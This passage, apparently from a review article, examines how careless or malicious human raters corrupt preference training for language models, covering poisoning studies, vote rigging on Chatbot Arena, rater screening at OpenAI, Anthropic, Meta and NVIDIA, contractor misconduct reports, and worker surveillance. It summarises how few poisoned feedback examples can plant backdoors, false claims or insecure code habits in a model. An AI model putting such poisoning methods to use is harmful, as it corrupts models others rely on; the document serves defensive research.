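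Fu and colleagues compared 22 open language models, all trained with DPO. Larger models were not consistently safer. In Meta's Llama 2 models, mentions rose by an average of 67 points at 7 billion parameters and 12 points at 13 billion. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, the average rise was greater in the larger model, at 78 points for 14 billion parameters and 31 for 7 billion. Without the trigger, most of the poisoned models behaved almost exactly like clean ones. These results are a better guide to the risk of buying preference data from an untrusted supplier than to the risk from raters, who usually can't rewrite the replies they judge.

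### Attacks through ordinary user feedback

Chatbot users have less control than paid raters, but anyone can become a user. Hillel and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary feedback mixed with feedback from a simulated attacker. Most of their experiments used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single up or down votes instead of comparisons. With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal over a correct one in up to 65% of tests, compared with 5% before the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

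The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. In the experiment with false financial news, 100 poisoned examples still had a strong effect among 10,000 clean ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that clean feedback on other subjects pushes the model in unrelated directions and so can't cancel the attack. This is a more extreme form of the 67% problem. The noise rate was about 1% overall, but if nobody else gave feedback on the subject, it was close to 100% there. The result also weakens the common assumption that a large volume of honest feedback dilutes a few bad votes, because dilution works only when honest users vote on the same things as the attacker.

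The attack was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers instead of choosing between two. It mostly failed for the invented animal and the financial news with ordinary amounts of poisoned data. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples among 10,000, 16% of the model's answers contained the false claim. Insecure programming habits were easier to teach. With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, 60% of the model's programs contained the weakness the attacker had rewarded. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen something the model already does than to make it contradict what it has learned.

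DPO seems to have been less vulnerable than KTO. After DPO training on the same data, the false claim appeared in about 11% of two-option tests and 5% of open answers. The paper calls these effects comparable to the KTO results, but they are several times smaller. Commercial systems may also have safeguards that experiments on open models don't include.

### Rigged votes in public rankings

Public rankings of language models are another target for hostile raters, and developers have a commercial reason to care where their models rank. Two studies simulated rigged voting on Chatbot Arena using about 1.7 million real votes, without interfering with the live site.

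*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that 322 rigged votes would have moved the fifth-ranked model to fourth place, and 3,127 would have moved it to first. Lower-ranked models had fewer votes and were easier to move. The leaderboard picks models at random and hides their names, so an attacker must also go through many comparisons that don't include the target model. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first would therefore have taken about 206,000 visits to the voting page. At the time, the operators knew of no attempt to rig the ranking.

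*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can influence a chosen model's rank even by voting on matchups between other models, because the Bradley-Terry fit links all the models' scores. In the paper's simulations, hundreds of votes could improve a model's rank, and 20,000 raised the tested models by an average of about ten places.

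The researchers tried several defenses in simulation. Suspending accounts that kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the gain from the crudest attack. A statistical test for unusual voting patterns caught some of the other attackers but missed those whose votes looked normal. The researchers also discarded votes that contradicted the existing ranking too strongly. At the strictest setting, this reduced one model's gain from about ten places to six or seven. This filter also discards honest votes that contradict the ranking. If a model wins 25% of its comparisons with a stronger rival, the strictest setting deletes all of those wins, which makes the gap between the two models look larger than it is.

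Other defenses make each vote more expensive for an attacker. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* recommends requiring a login, limiting the number of votes per account, and asking voters to solve a puzzle that is hard for bots. If each account could visit the voting page only 50 times, the 206,000 visits would require more than 4,000 accounts. According to the study, these measures make an attack much more expensive but cannot stop someone who can afford to hire many real voters. Logins may also change how honest people use the site, because they would no longer be anonymous.

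### Comparing the defenses

Researchers have tested most of these defenses only against simulated attackers, and mostly on factual labels or leaderboard votes.

| Defense | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Giving less weight to busy raters | Ueda and colleagues improved accuracy against simulated colluders on four datasets | Many accounts that each do an ordinary amount of work |
| Merging suspects into one vote | Traganitis and Giannakis tested it with simulated adversaries on six real datasets | Suspects who corrupt only a few items |
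| Random assignment | Ma and Olshevsky proved a guarantee that relies on it | Users who write their own prompts |
| Logins and vote limits | *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates how much they raise an attacker's costs | Attackers who can pay many real people |
| Discarding surprising votes | Min and colleagues reduced the effect of rigging in simulation | Honest surprises |
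| One trusted rater | Traganitis and Giannakis used it to tell the honest group from the other | Subtle raters, whom the grouping misses |
| Checking labels topic by topic | None of these studies tested it | Attacks that cut across the developer's topics |

In the 10,000-comparison example, suppose 50 raters each label 200 comparisons. If raters choose their own work, one person could supply all 200 reversed labels the attack needs. With random assignment, each rater sees about six comparisons on the topic, so the attackers would need 34 of the 50 raters. If raters choose their work but can label at most ten comparisons on any topic, the attackers would need 20.

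This kind of cap applies to each account, so it does little good if one person can open 20 accounts. Caps should therefore be combined with identity checks. A larger workforce can't replace either. Guo and Kong show that the harm adversaries can do under the best aggregation rule depends on their share of the experts, not on how many experts there are. Guo and Kong's truncated mean also limits influence, but in a choice between two answers it never changes which answer is ahead, so it can't correct the result on an item where colluders outnumber honest raters.

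Ma and Olshevsky found that adversaries did the most damage when they acted together and rated the same items as many other raters. Assigning items at random makes that overlap harder to get, but a developer can do this only with paid raters, because chatbot users decide what to talk about. For user feedback, the developer could instead have paid raters judge a sample of the upvoted replies before training on them. Their ratings would supply some of the honest opposition that was missing in Hillel and colleagues' experiments.

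Another defense is to calculate in advance how much harm an attacker could do. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops guaranteed limits on the damage from attackers who adapt during training. It applies them to a reward model that predicts helpfulness and correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a public dataset. That model is a linear formula applied to fixed features of the text, far simpler than the reward models developers use to train chatbots.

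Trusted labels are the most direct check on a subtle attack, provided the developer sorts the results by topic. If each topic in the dataset has about 300 comparisons, an expert who checks 20 per topic needs to judge about 670 in all. About 13 of the 20 labels on the attacked topic would be wrong. A clean topic would show only about five disagreements even if honest raters disagreed with the expert a quarter of the time, so the attacked topic would stand out.

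The same 670 checks drawn at random from the whole dataset would also include about 20 on the attacked topic. But a developer who looked only at the total would see about 13 errors in 670, or 2%, and would probably be satisfied. Sorting the existing labels by topic requires no further checks, but the developer's topics must match the attacker's target, and a backdoor that depends on a rare word could be spread thinly across all the topics.

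## Reports from working pipelines

Developers who have written about their own pipelines describe simpler precautions. They test applicants, compare raters' answers with each other's or with the developers' own, and dismiss people who do badly. Five of the six projects in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so they show what developers have tried rather than how the same companies screen raters now.

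| Developer and project | Main screening | Agreement reported | Noise accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries (2020) | Paid trial, then dismissal of the weakest raters | Raters with each other: 72% | Usually one label per comparison, including unsure ones |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | Test of judgment, mainly on sensitive content | Raters with each other: 73% | Disagreement on about a quarter of choices |
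| Anthropic, helpful and harmless replies (2022) | Spot checks of raters' writing | Raters with researchers: 63% | All but the weakest preferences |
| Meta, Llama 2 (2023) | Four entry tests | 80% match with Meta's criteria needed to pass one test | Up to 20% mismatch on that test |
| NVIDIA, HelpSteer2 (2024) | Repeated review, removal of untrusted raters | Kappa of 0.79 for helpfulness, after filtering | Scores up to 2 points apart on a five-point scale |
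| NVIDIA, HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Strict recruitment, removal of weak raters | Kappa of 0.89, after filtering | Smaller disagreements only |

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. NVIDIA's version penalizes large differences between scores more than small ones. Its values can't be compared with the percentages in the other rows.

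### OpenAI's early test of filtering

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI had raters choose between two summaries of the same text. New raters did a paid trial, and OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with its researchers often enough. After that, 10% to 20% of each rater's work came from a shared pool. OpenAI used this shared work to compare raters and fired the weakest.

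OpenAI then tried filtering the remaining data, which generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels that raters had marked as less confident were less useful than the others, but still better to keep than to drop. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with others did not help. This is roughly what one would expect if errors are random flips, since a label that is right only 65% of the time is still worth about 0.09 clean labels. The account is brief and gives no accuracy figures for these tests. OpenAI had already dismissed its worst raters, so the result doesn't show that an unscreened crowd would be safe to use.

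Many of the remaining disagreements probably came from comparisons that were hard to judge. On one set, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Filtering out everyone who often disagreed with a researcher could therefore have excluded some of the researchers too.

Taking the majority vote of three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. The earlier arithmetic supports this choice, because at these rates three single labels on different comparisons carry about twice as much information as one majority vote of three (3 × 0.44² = 0.58, compared with 0.54² = 0.29).

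OpenAI also checked whether raters' standards were shifting together, which agreement between raters would not reveal. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from the same early model, so a change in how often raters chose one kind would have shown that their preferences had shifted. Raters chose each kind at a roughly constant rate.

### Screened raters who agreed less

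InstructGPT's prompts covered more subjects, some of them sensitive, so OpenAI tested whether applicants could handle them. Applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and said which topics or cultural groups they could judge sensitive speech about. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with its researchers on flagging and ranking, and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. These cutoffs were soft, and the final choice of raters was subjective.

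OpenAI also hired a second group through the same suppliers, without the screening test, to check whether the model pleased people who had not helped train it. Members of this group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points), compared with 72.6% (±1.5 points) for the screened raters. The gap is larger than the reported margins of error.

High agreement among raters is poor evidence that screening has worked. Raters who all prefer the longer answer agree easily, while raters who notice subtle problems may disagree about how serious they are. Low agreement among raters who passed a screening test therefore doesn't mean the test chose worse raters.

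In another experiment, OpenAI checked how much the reward model depended on particular raters by dividing them into five groups, training on four, and evaluating on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by raters they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by the others. Most of what they had learned therefore carried over to new raters, though all the raters had passed the same test.

### Anthropic relied on volume

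Anthropic chose not to filter by label quality when it collected Anthropic-HH, the dataset that Wu later corrupted and Yeh and Li later cleaned. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well, and their writing was easier to check than their labels. The researchers hoped that a large, varied dataset would be about as good value for money as a smaller one with more checks.

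They evaluated only their roughly 20 most prolific workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small tasks, who together supplied about 80% of the data. They kept working with those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. They also banned a few workers for very poor work and dropped comparisons in which the worker had expressed only the weakest preference.

When Bai and colleagues later judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. The workers were therefore wrong about 37% of the time if the researchers were always right, while each group was wrong about 25% of the time if both were equally accurate and made independent errors. The researchers suspect that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model also did worse on it than on the full test set.

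Training seems to have averaged out some of the workers' errors. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, although it had learned only from the workers' labels. But training could not average out errors that the workers shared. Workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, and Anthropic hadn't expected them to check many facts.

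Relying on so few people also increases the harm that one malicious worker could do. If 20 workers supply 80% of the data, each supplies 4% on average, close to the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed to plant a backdoor in a language model.

### Meta tested applicants, NVIDIA filtered ratings

People who applied to rate answers for Meta took four tests, according to *Llama 2* (2023). The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading and writing, and applicants had to score 90% on its first part. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and writing, and applicants had to match Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers. In the third, they graded and ranked answers to 31 questions, and in the fourth they wrote replies to at least six prompts.

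If 40 of the 42 questions on the second test counted toward the 80% pass mark, a person choosing at random between two options would almost never pass. Someone who agreed with Meta's criteria 85% of the time would pass in 86% of attempts, and someone who agreed 75% of the time would pass in 30%. The test therefore keeps out people who answer at random, but like any entry test, it can't catch people who stop trying after they pass. It also turns away careful people whose views on sensitive topics differ from Meta's. Meta may have wanted that, since a company can reasonably ask raters to apply its guidelines.

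NVIDIA did more of its filtering after the ratings came in. For its first dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023), raters took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses, and then one person rated each response. For the next version, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe a much longer process:

- About 1,000 people in the United States, hired through the data company Scale AI, scored responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. At least three people rated each response.
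- If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it, and NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed best.
- Human reviewers at Scale AI checked every rating at least twice, and the company removed the work of raters it did not trust or who consistently disagreed with others.
- NVIDIA then dropped about 10% of the samples because their helpfulness scores were still more than 2 points apart.

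NVIDIA and Scale AI excluded about half of the ratings they collected. Over the same period, kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71, then to 0.79 after the last step.

Some of this increase was inevitable, because keeping the closest three of five scores produces agreement even among people who haven't read the response. If five people pick scores from 0 to 4 at random, three of the scores will lie within a point of each other 89% of the time. If only three people pick, their scores will be that close 23% of the time. This selection can't explain the whole increase, because an average of 3.41 raters per sample implies that only about one sample in five had two extra raters. NVIDIA had also clarified its instructions, for example on how to judge helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. But the last rise, from 0.71 to 0.79, came entirely from deleting samples on which people disagreed.

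A better test of the data is how well a model trained on it performs. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3 70B and measured how often each one preferred the better of two answers on RewardBench, a public test. The model trained on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 pairs scored 88.8%, compared with 73.9% for one trained on Anthropic-HH, which has more than ten times as many pairs. This favors careful collection over volume, but it doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because newer and stronger models had written most of HelpSteer2's answers and its raters had scored five separate qualities instead of picking a winner.

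NVIDIA used the same approach again in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which has 40,476 comparisons, about a fifth of them on code and another fifth in languages other than English. The paper credits its kappa of 0.89 to strict recruitment, removal of weak raters, and deletion of outlying ratings and samples with high disagreement. As with HelpSteer2, these deletions raise kappa whether or not the deleted ratings were wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters can disagree because of taste, and say they allowed a 2-point difference partly for that reason.

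### Raters who use chatbots

Most of the recent detail about bad raters has come from journalists rather than developers. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology news site 404 Media, describes how hundreds of OpenAI contractors judge ChatGPT's answers. They read a real user's prompt, summarize what the user wants, then rate and critique several answers. They choose tasks from a dashboard. If they can choose individual prompts, the pipeline loses the protection that random assignment gives against raters who target one topic.

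Eight days later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using chatbots to do this kind of work. One contractor said it was the surest way to get fired, and that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Another admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which hires raters for AI developers. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

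A leaked document tells reviewers of contractors' work not to use AI detectors, because "they are not reliable", and to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. The signs they look for include repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and unusually fast work.

Arithmetic supports the advice about patterns. Suppose 5% of critiques are AI-written, and a detector catches 60% of those but also flags 2% of the critiques that people write themselves. About four in ten of its flags would be false. But over 100 critiques, an honest rater would get about two flags, while a rater who always used a chatbot would get about 60. Counting flags distinguishes the two reliably only if false flags are spread evenly across honest raters. If someone naturally writes in a style that a detector or a human reviewer associates with AI, most of the false flags will fall on that person, and their overall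 pattern will wrongly suggest that they use a chatbot.

Most of these signs also depend on written text. A rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better, clicks on its choice and writes the critique unaided would show few of them. This kind of chatbot use is the more serious problem for preference training, because raters who use similar chatbots make similar mistakes.

Cox also interviewed a fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies. This person said they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, sometimes to sabotage the training. They doubted it mattered much, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

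That is probably right for one rater. Suppose honest raters are wrong 25% of the time, and this person chooses at random half the time and otherwise tries to pick the worse answer with the same skill. They would be wrong 62.5% of the time. One such person among 300 raises the overall noise rate by about 0.1 percentage points, but if a tenth of the workforce did the same, it would rise by nearly 4 points. Someone who always rated this way would fail the earlier 20-question test about 99% of the time. If the story is true, either the companies did not use such a test or the contractor answered more carefully when tested.

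All of this comes from leaked documents and four anonymous people. These sources are good evidence that raters use chatbots, that companies dismiss people for it, and that at least one rater claims to have voted for bad answers on purpose, but they can't show how common any of this is. "Tons" in a workforce of 10,000 could mean 1% or 10%, and nobody can count the people who weren't caught. The sources also can't show how the ratings affected a model, which depends on how many ratings reached training and whether the errors were correlated.

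### Spam in a project for Google

In 2025, the business magazine Inc. reported on internal documents from a Scale AI project to train Google's models, as summarized in Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. The project was supposed to employ experts in relevant fields, but according to the documents, contributors submitted gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT between March 2023 and April 2024. Former contractors said many were paid anyway because there were too few people to catch them. Some whom the company did catch came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

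A former manager said that nobody verified the degrees clients required, and that Scale AI once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. A Scale AI spokesperson said the story contained many inaccuracies and that the company had clear safeguards to remove spam before customers received any data.

Both accounts could be partly true, because the documents concern what contributors submitted and the company's defense concerns what Google received. Nobody outside the two companies can tell how much spam got through without a sample of the delivered data. The report shows how filtering can fail at the first step. If a rejected rater can open another account, the company has to identify the same person again without the record that led to the rejection.

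Scale AI's responses were also crude. It advised supervisors to check submissions with ZeroGPT, an AI detector. Reviewers on OpenAI's projects are now barred from using such tools. Some Scale memos told staff to turn away or remove contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Banning a country removes its honest raters along with the spammers, and a VPN can get around the ban. Anthropic had also limited recruitment by location, after spot checks suggested that work from MTurk workers in general, and from those abroad, was of much lower quality, but Bai and colleagues note that they did not study this systematically.

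### Are chatbots answering surveys?

Survey researchers have tried to measure a similar problem. A 2025 PNAS study by the political scientist Sean Westwood found that AI chatbots could technically get into online survey data. A 2026 study funded by Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, looked for signs that this was already happening. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers both studies.

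The Prolific study used about 4,800 responses bought from 12 companies and flagged fewer than 1% as probably containing machine-written text. It flagged about 16% of another 400 responses from MTurk. Many of the flagged answers were inconsistent or showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure. The lead author, Andrew Gordon, therefore thinks that most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots.

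Prolific has a financial interest in the result, since it sells access to survey participants. It also built the detection tool, and two of the authors work there. Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate. He cites this financial interest and says outsiders can't verify the findings because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool.

In Prolific's own test, the tool identified all 125 surveys that chatbots had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. With only 124 human surveys, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 2.4%, so the flags at the 12 companies could all be mistakes. The 16% on MTurk is too high to explain that way. The test used five AI systems in a setting that Prolific chose, and a fraudster who adapts to the tool may be harder to catch. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, so its results apply to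 people who had already passed a reputation filter.

Westwood's result concerns what chatbots can do, and Prolific's concerns what they were doing in one set of surveys, so the two are compatible. Neither measures how often raters use AI, and raters do different work for different pay than survey respondents. But if chatbots answer more consistently than people, they will pass attention and consistency checks, and a developer who tightens those checks could end up with a larger share of chatbot answers.

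### What screening costs the people screened

If detectors are unreliable and rejected raters return under new names, companies have a reason to watch how people work and to check who they are. On October 27, 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. The complaints concern Outlier, Scale AI's platform for AI training work, which has more than 900,000 freelancers, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*.

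According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, the complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow people while they work, and that the tracking records keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. A research group found that the recorded data could be turned into a video of the whole session. Workers must also send identity documents and a video of their face to an outside company. The complaints object that these checks are invasive and that Outlier repeats them without explanation.

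Some of this could help find bad raters. A long critique that appears after only a few keystrokes was probably pasted from elsewhere, and an identity check makes it harder for a banned person to return. Repeated checks could also catch people who buy already verified accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports a black market in European accounts for AI training platforms, where one advertisement showed a screenshot of an Outlier dashboard.

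Other alleged tracking has no obvious connection with quality. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) describes claims that advertising trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while people worked.

Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day. It says it discloses its practices and contributors consent to them, as EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) also reports. In early November, Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) noted that regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

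Workers also complain about the standards they have to meet. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Their report lists unclear evaluation metrics among the ways workers lack control over their jobs, and loss of access to work among the reasons they struggle financially. In the survey, 87% said they regularly get tasks they aren't adequately trained for. Of those with a target time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

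A small survey by a union and an advocacy group may overrepresent unhappy workers, so these percentages may not hold for raters in general. The complaints still matter for filtering, because a conscientious person with too little time and training can produce the same data as a careless one. Replacing that person does not help if the next rater works under the same conditions. Time limits could also conflict with checks for AI use, because a rater who works very fast to meet the limit looks like someone using a chatbot.

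People who lose access may never learn why. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes an Outlier worker who said they had earned $20 to $30 when the company suspended their account for breaking its policy. The worker said they received no pay and no proper answer to their questions. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions, so only the worker's account is available. Under the leaked instructions for OpenAI's projects, reviewers must also not explain to raters why they suspect AI use, since that would help people hide it, but this secrecy makes it hard for an innocent person to contest the charge.

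Companies sometimes exclude raters by mistake. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, describes publicly accessible files in which Scale AI sorted workers into categories such as high quality, low quality and cheating, and listed some it had wrongly banned.

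## What each approach requires of a pipeline

A developer who may want to exclude raters has to prepare before collecting ratings, because nobody can add rater identities, repeated items or gold questions to a finished dataset. Using a robust loss requires less preparation during data collection, but the developer needs information about the errors that can't be learned from the labels alone.

### What filtering needs

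Every label needs a rater ID that stays the same across sessions. The training team can work with pseudonyms, but whoever hires the raters has to link each pseudonym to one person, or an excluded rater can return under a new pseudonym. Many open preference datasets lack these IDs, as Huang and colleagues note, so their users can't exclude individual raters.

The record should also show how each item was displayed to the rater. Ghafouri and colleagues say that finding raters who favor a position requires randomized order. To find raters who read a criterion differently, the developer needs several items about the same quality, all linked to the rater.

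Gold questions have to stay secret, and the developer has to keep replacing them. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, by Checco, Bates and Demartini, shows that colluding workers can exploit the limited size of a gold set. If a project needs 1,500 gold answers and has a pool of 50 questions, each question appears 30 times, far more often than any ordinary pair. With a pool of 500, each question appears three times.

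A reward model can help find enough golden questions. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) select the pairs on which a reward model is most certain. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model matched the recorded label on over 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most certain. Some of the selected questions could still have wrong answer keys, and Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that experts check the candidates.

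Questions used to check raters must have clear answers, because answers to close calls are weak evidence of effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* estimates that on three preference datasets, where many pairs are close, even an ideal test needs 100 to 500 checked labels to tell a fully attentive rater from one who sometimes clicks at random. By the paper's formula, for a rater who pays attention to 90% of items, checking a pair on which nine people in ten agree gives about 23 times as much information about effort as checking one on which seven in ten agree. But a rater who spots an obviously dangerous answer may still misjudge which of two decent ones is better, and clear questions can't test for that.

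Filtering also needs an appeal route, since some honest raters will fail by chance. Appeals are becoming a legal matter in Europe. The European Union's Platform Work Directive required member states to have national rules in force by December 2, 2026. The rules give platform workers human review of significant automated decisions and a way to contest them (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). A platform that suspends an account must also give written reasons (Fisher Phillips, *New EU Platform Work Directive Impacts Freelancers and Gig Economy*). Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026) reports that only four countries met the deadline. News coverage mostly mentions drivers and couriers, but a rating platform with European workers would be wise to plan for the same duties.

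Giving reasons uses up gold questions, because a rater who sees which ones they missed can pass them on. The developer can show the missed questions and then retire them. If 15 raters appeal after missing six or seven questions each, the developer would retire about 100 of the 500 questions in the pool.

### What tolerance needs

A robust loss needs an estimate of the noise rate, and each way of measuring it is biased. Gold questions underestimate it because they are easier than ordinary pairs. Repeated items miss errors that a rater makes both times. Comparing raters with an expert counts differences of taste as errors. A developer can treat the gold and repeat estimates as lower limits and the expert estimate as an upper limit, then train with several noise rates in between.

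The developer needs a trusted validation set to choose among those settings. Suppose two settings produce reward models that disagree on 10% of pairs, and one model is right 2 percentage points more often than the other. It takes about 1,000 trusted comparisons for that gap to reach twice its standard error. If a quarter of the validation labels are random flips, the measured gap halves and the developer needs about 4,000 comparisons. If the validation labels share the raters' systematic errors, collecting more of them won't reliably identify the better model.

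Tolerating bad raters also requires more labels. At a noise rate of 25%, a pipeline in theory needs four times as many labels as it would with clean data. A project on a specialist subject may never collect that many, and 500 labels from trusted experts would be as useful as 2,000 from raters with that noise rate.

### One budget of 30,000 judgments

Suppose 100 raters give 300 judgments each, and the honest raters are right 75% of the time and make independent errors. The developer could collect one judgment on each of 30,000 pairs, or three on each of 10,000 pairs.

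A mixed design uses 5% of the budget, or 1,500 judgments, for gold questions. The other 28,500 cover 23,750 pairs, of which 2,375 get three ratings each and the other 21,375 get one.

| | Every pair once | Every pair three times | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs covered | 30,000 | 10,000 | 23,750 |
| Gold answers per rater | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Comparisons with colleagues per rater | 0 | 600 | About 140 |
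| Error rate when telling clickers from honest raters | No direct test | Under 1% | About 5% |
| Value in clean labels, all raters honest | 7,500 | 5,000 | 6,500 |
| Value after removing ten clickers | 6,750 | 4,700 | 5,900 |

The error rates are for a pool of 100 raters in which ten click at random. In the mixed design, nine or ten of these clickers and about five honest raters would fail on a score that combines gold answers and agreement. The values are calculated with the same rule for random flips as before, and the last row is for a developer who finds every clicker and removes nobody else.

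Rating every pair once gives the most training signal but no direct evidence about raters. The developer can still compare each rater with a reward model trained on everyone else's labels, as long as each label has a rater ID. Even if that model is right on only 70% of pairs, comparing 300 labels per rater misjudges about 4% of honest raters and 4% of clickers. This check requires no extra judgments, which makes recording IDs the most efficient step in this example. However, the model is trained on labels from the same workforce, so the check will miss any bias that most raters share.

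Rating everything three times is the best way to expose people who click independently of one another. It also helps detect colluders, since any two raters share about six items, compared with one or two in the mixed design. Six matching answers are too few to show that two people are colluding, but ten colluders would have about 270 matches and no mismatches among themselves. This approach loses a third of the training signal and two thirds of the coverage.

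Removing clickers hardly justifies the mixed design. If the developer keeps everyone, rates each pair once and uses the corrected loss, the data with ten clickers is still equivalent to about 6,100 clean labels, compared with 5,900 for the mixed design. The two designs are equivalent when about 12% of raters are clickers, or at a higher share if the developer also removes honest raters by mistake.

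A better reason to choose the mixed design is that the developer can pool the 1,500 gold answers to measure the workforce's error rate and detect an attack on a single topic. The pooled answers give the error rate on clear questions to within about 2 points. If the gold questions cover topics in proportion to the work, a topic that makes up 3% of the work gets about 45 gold answers. Honest raters would get about 11 of those wrong. If attackers had reversed two thirds of the answers on that topic, at least 30 would be wrong, even though no single rater's 15 answers would look unusual. The developer can detect the attack this way only if the attackers can't recognize the gold questions.

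### How pay changes effort

Carelessness depends partly on what raters are paid for, though we have treated it as a fixed trait in the budget so far. If reading a pair carefully takes 5 cents' worth of a rater's time and clicking takes none, a rater on a fixed rate who clicks through 300 pairs without reading them saves $15 worth of time and earns the same.

Now the developer pays a bonus for each correct gold answer. The rater can't tell which 5% of items are gold, so reading any one item carefully raises the expected bonus by

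0.05 × (gain in accuracy) × (bonus per correct gold answer)

If careful reading raises accuracy on the gold questions from 50% to 75%, the bonus for each correct gold answer has to be $4 to cover the 5 cents of effort per item. If the questions are clear enough that careful readers get 95% right, $2.22 is enough. A rater who can recognize the 15 gold questions among the 300 items has no incentive to read the other 285.

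Many companies would find it simpler to pay one bonus to everyone above a pass mark, but that leaves raters room to slack off. With 100 gold questions and a pass mark of 80, a careful rater with 95% accuracy almost always passes. If the same rater clicks at random on a fifth of the items, their accuracy drops to about 86%, but they still pass about 97% of the time.

*How Humans Help LLMs* measures how far the company's payoff falls short of an ideal in which it can see effort directly. With a pass-mark bonus, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checked items. With pay that rises steadily with the score, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the paper proves that no other payment scheme has a better rate. Going from 25 checks to 100 cuts the shortfall to about 42% of its original size under the bonus and to 25% under steady pay. Liu, Cai and colleagues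 extend the bonus result to a broader class of ways to estimate effort, and find that steady pay gives the company less precise control over the level of effort a rater chooses. The proofs assume that raters dislike risk and that the company knows enough about their costs to predict how they will respond. Real companies would have to guess at those costs.

The experimental evidence is thinner. Liu, Cai and colleagues recruited 90 people to judge which of two answers was safer. Each judged nine pairs, including two gold questions, and could earn a bonus worth half the base pay for getting both right. For half the raters, the gold questions looked like any other pair, while for the rest they included an instruction to select a particular answer.

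| Gold questions | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed gold | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, failed gold |
|---|---|---|
| Looked ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated the groups by 11 points, and the instructions separated them by 7. With 45 people per version, chance could easily produce that 4-point difference. The researchers suggest that realistic gold questions influence people's behavior more, but they offered everyone the bonus. Without a group on fixed pay, the experiment shows how well gold questions sort raters but can't show whether the bonus made anyone try harder.

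### Why pay for agreement rewards guessing

Paying raters when they match a colleague needs no gold questions, which makes it tempting. The trouble starts when a rater expects colleagues to see things differently. Suppose 90% of replies are safe, and raters judge safe and unsafe replies correctly 75% of the time. A rater reads one reply and thinks it is unsafe. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it really is unsafe is

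(0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 25%

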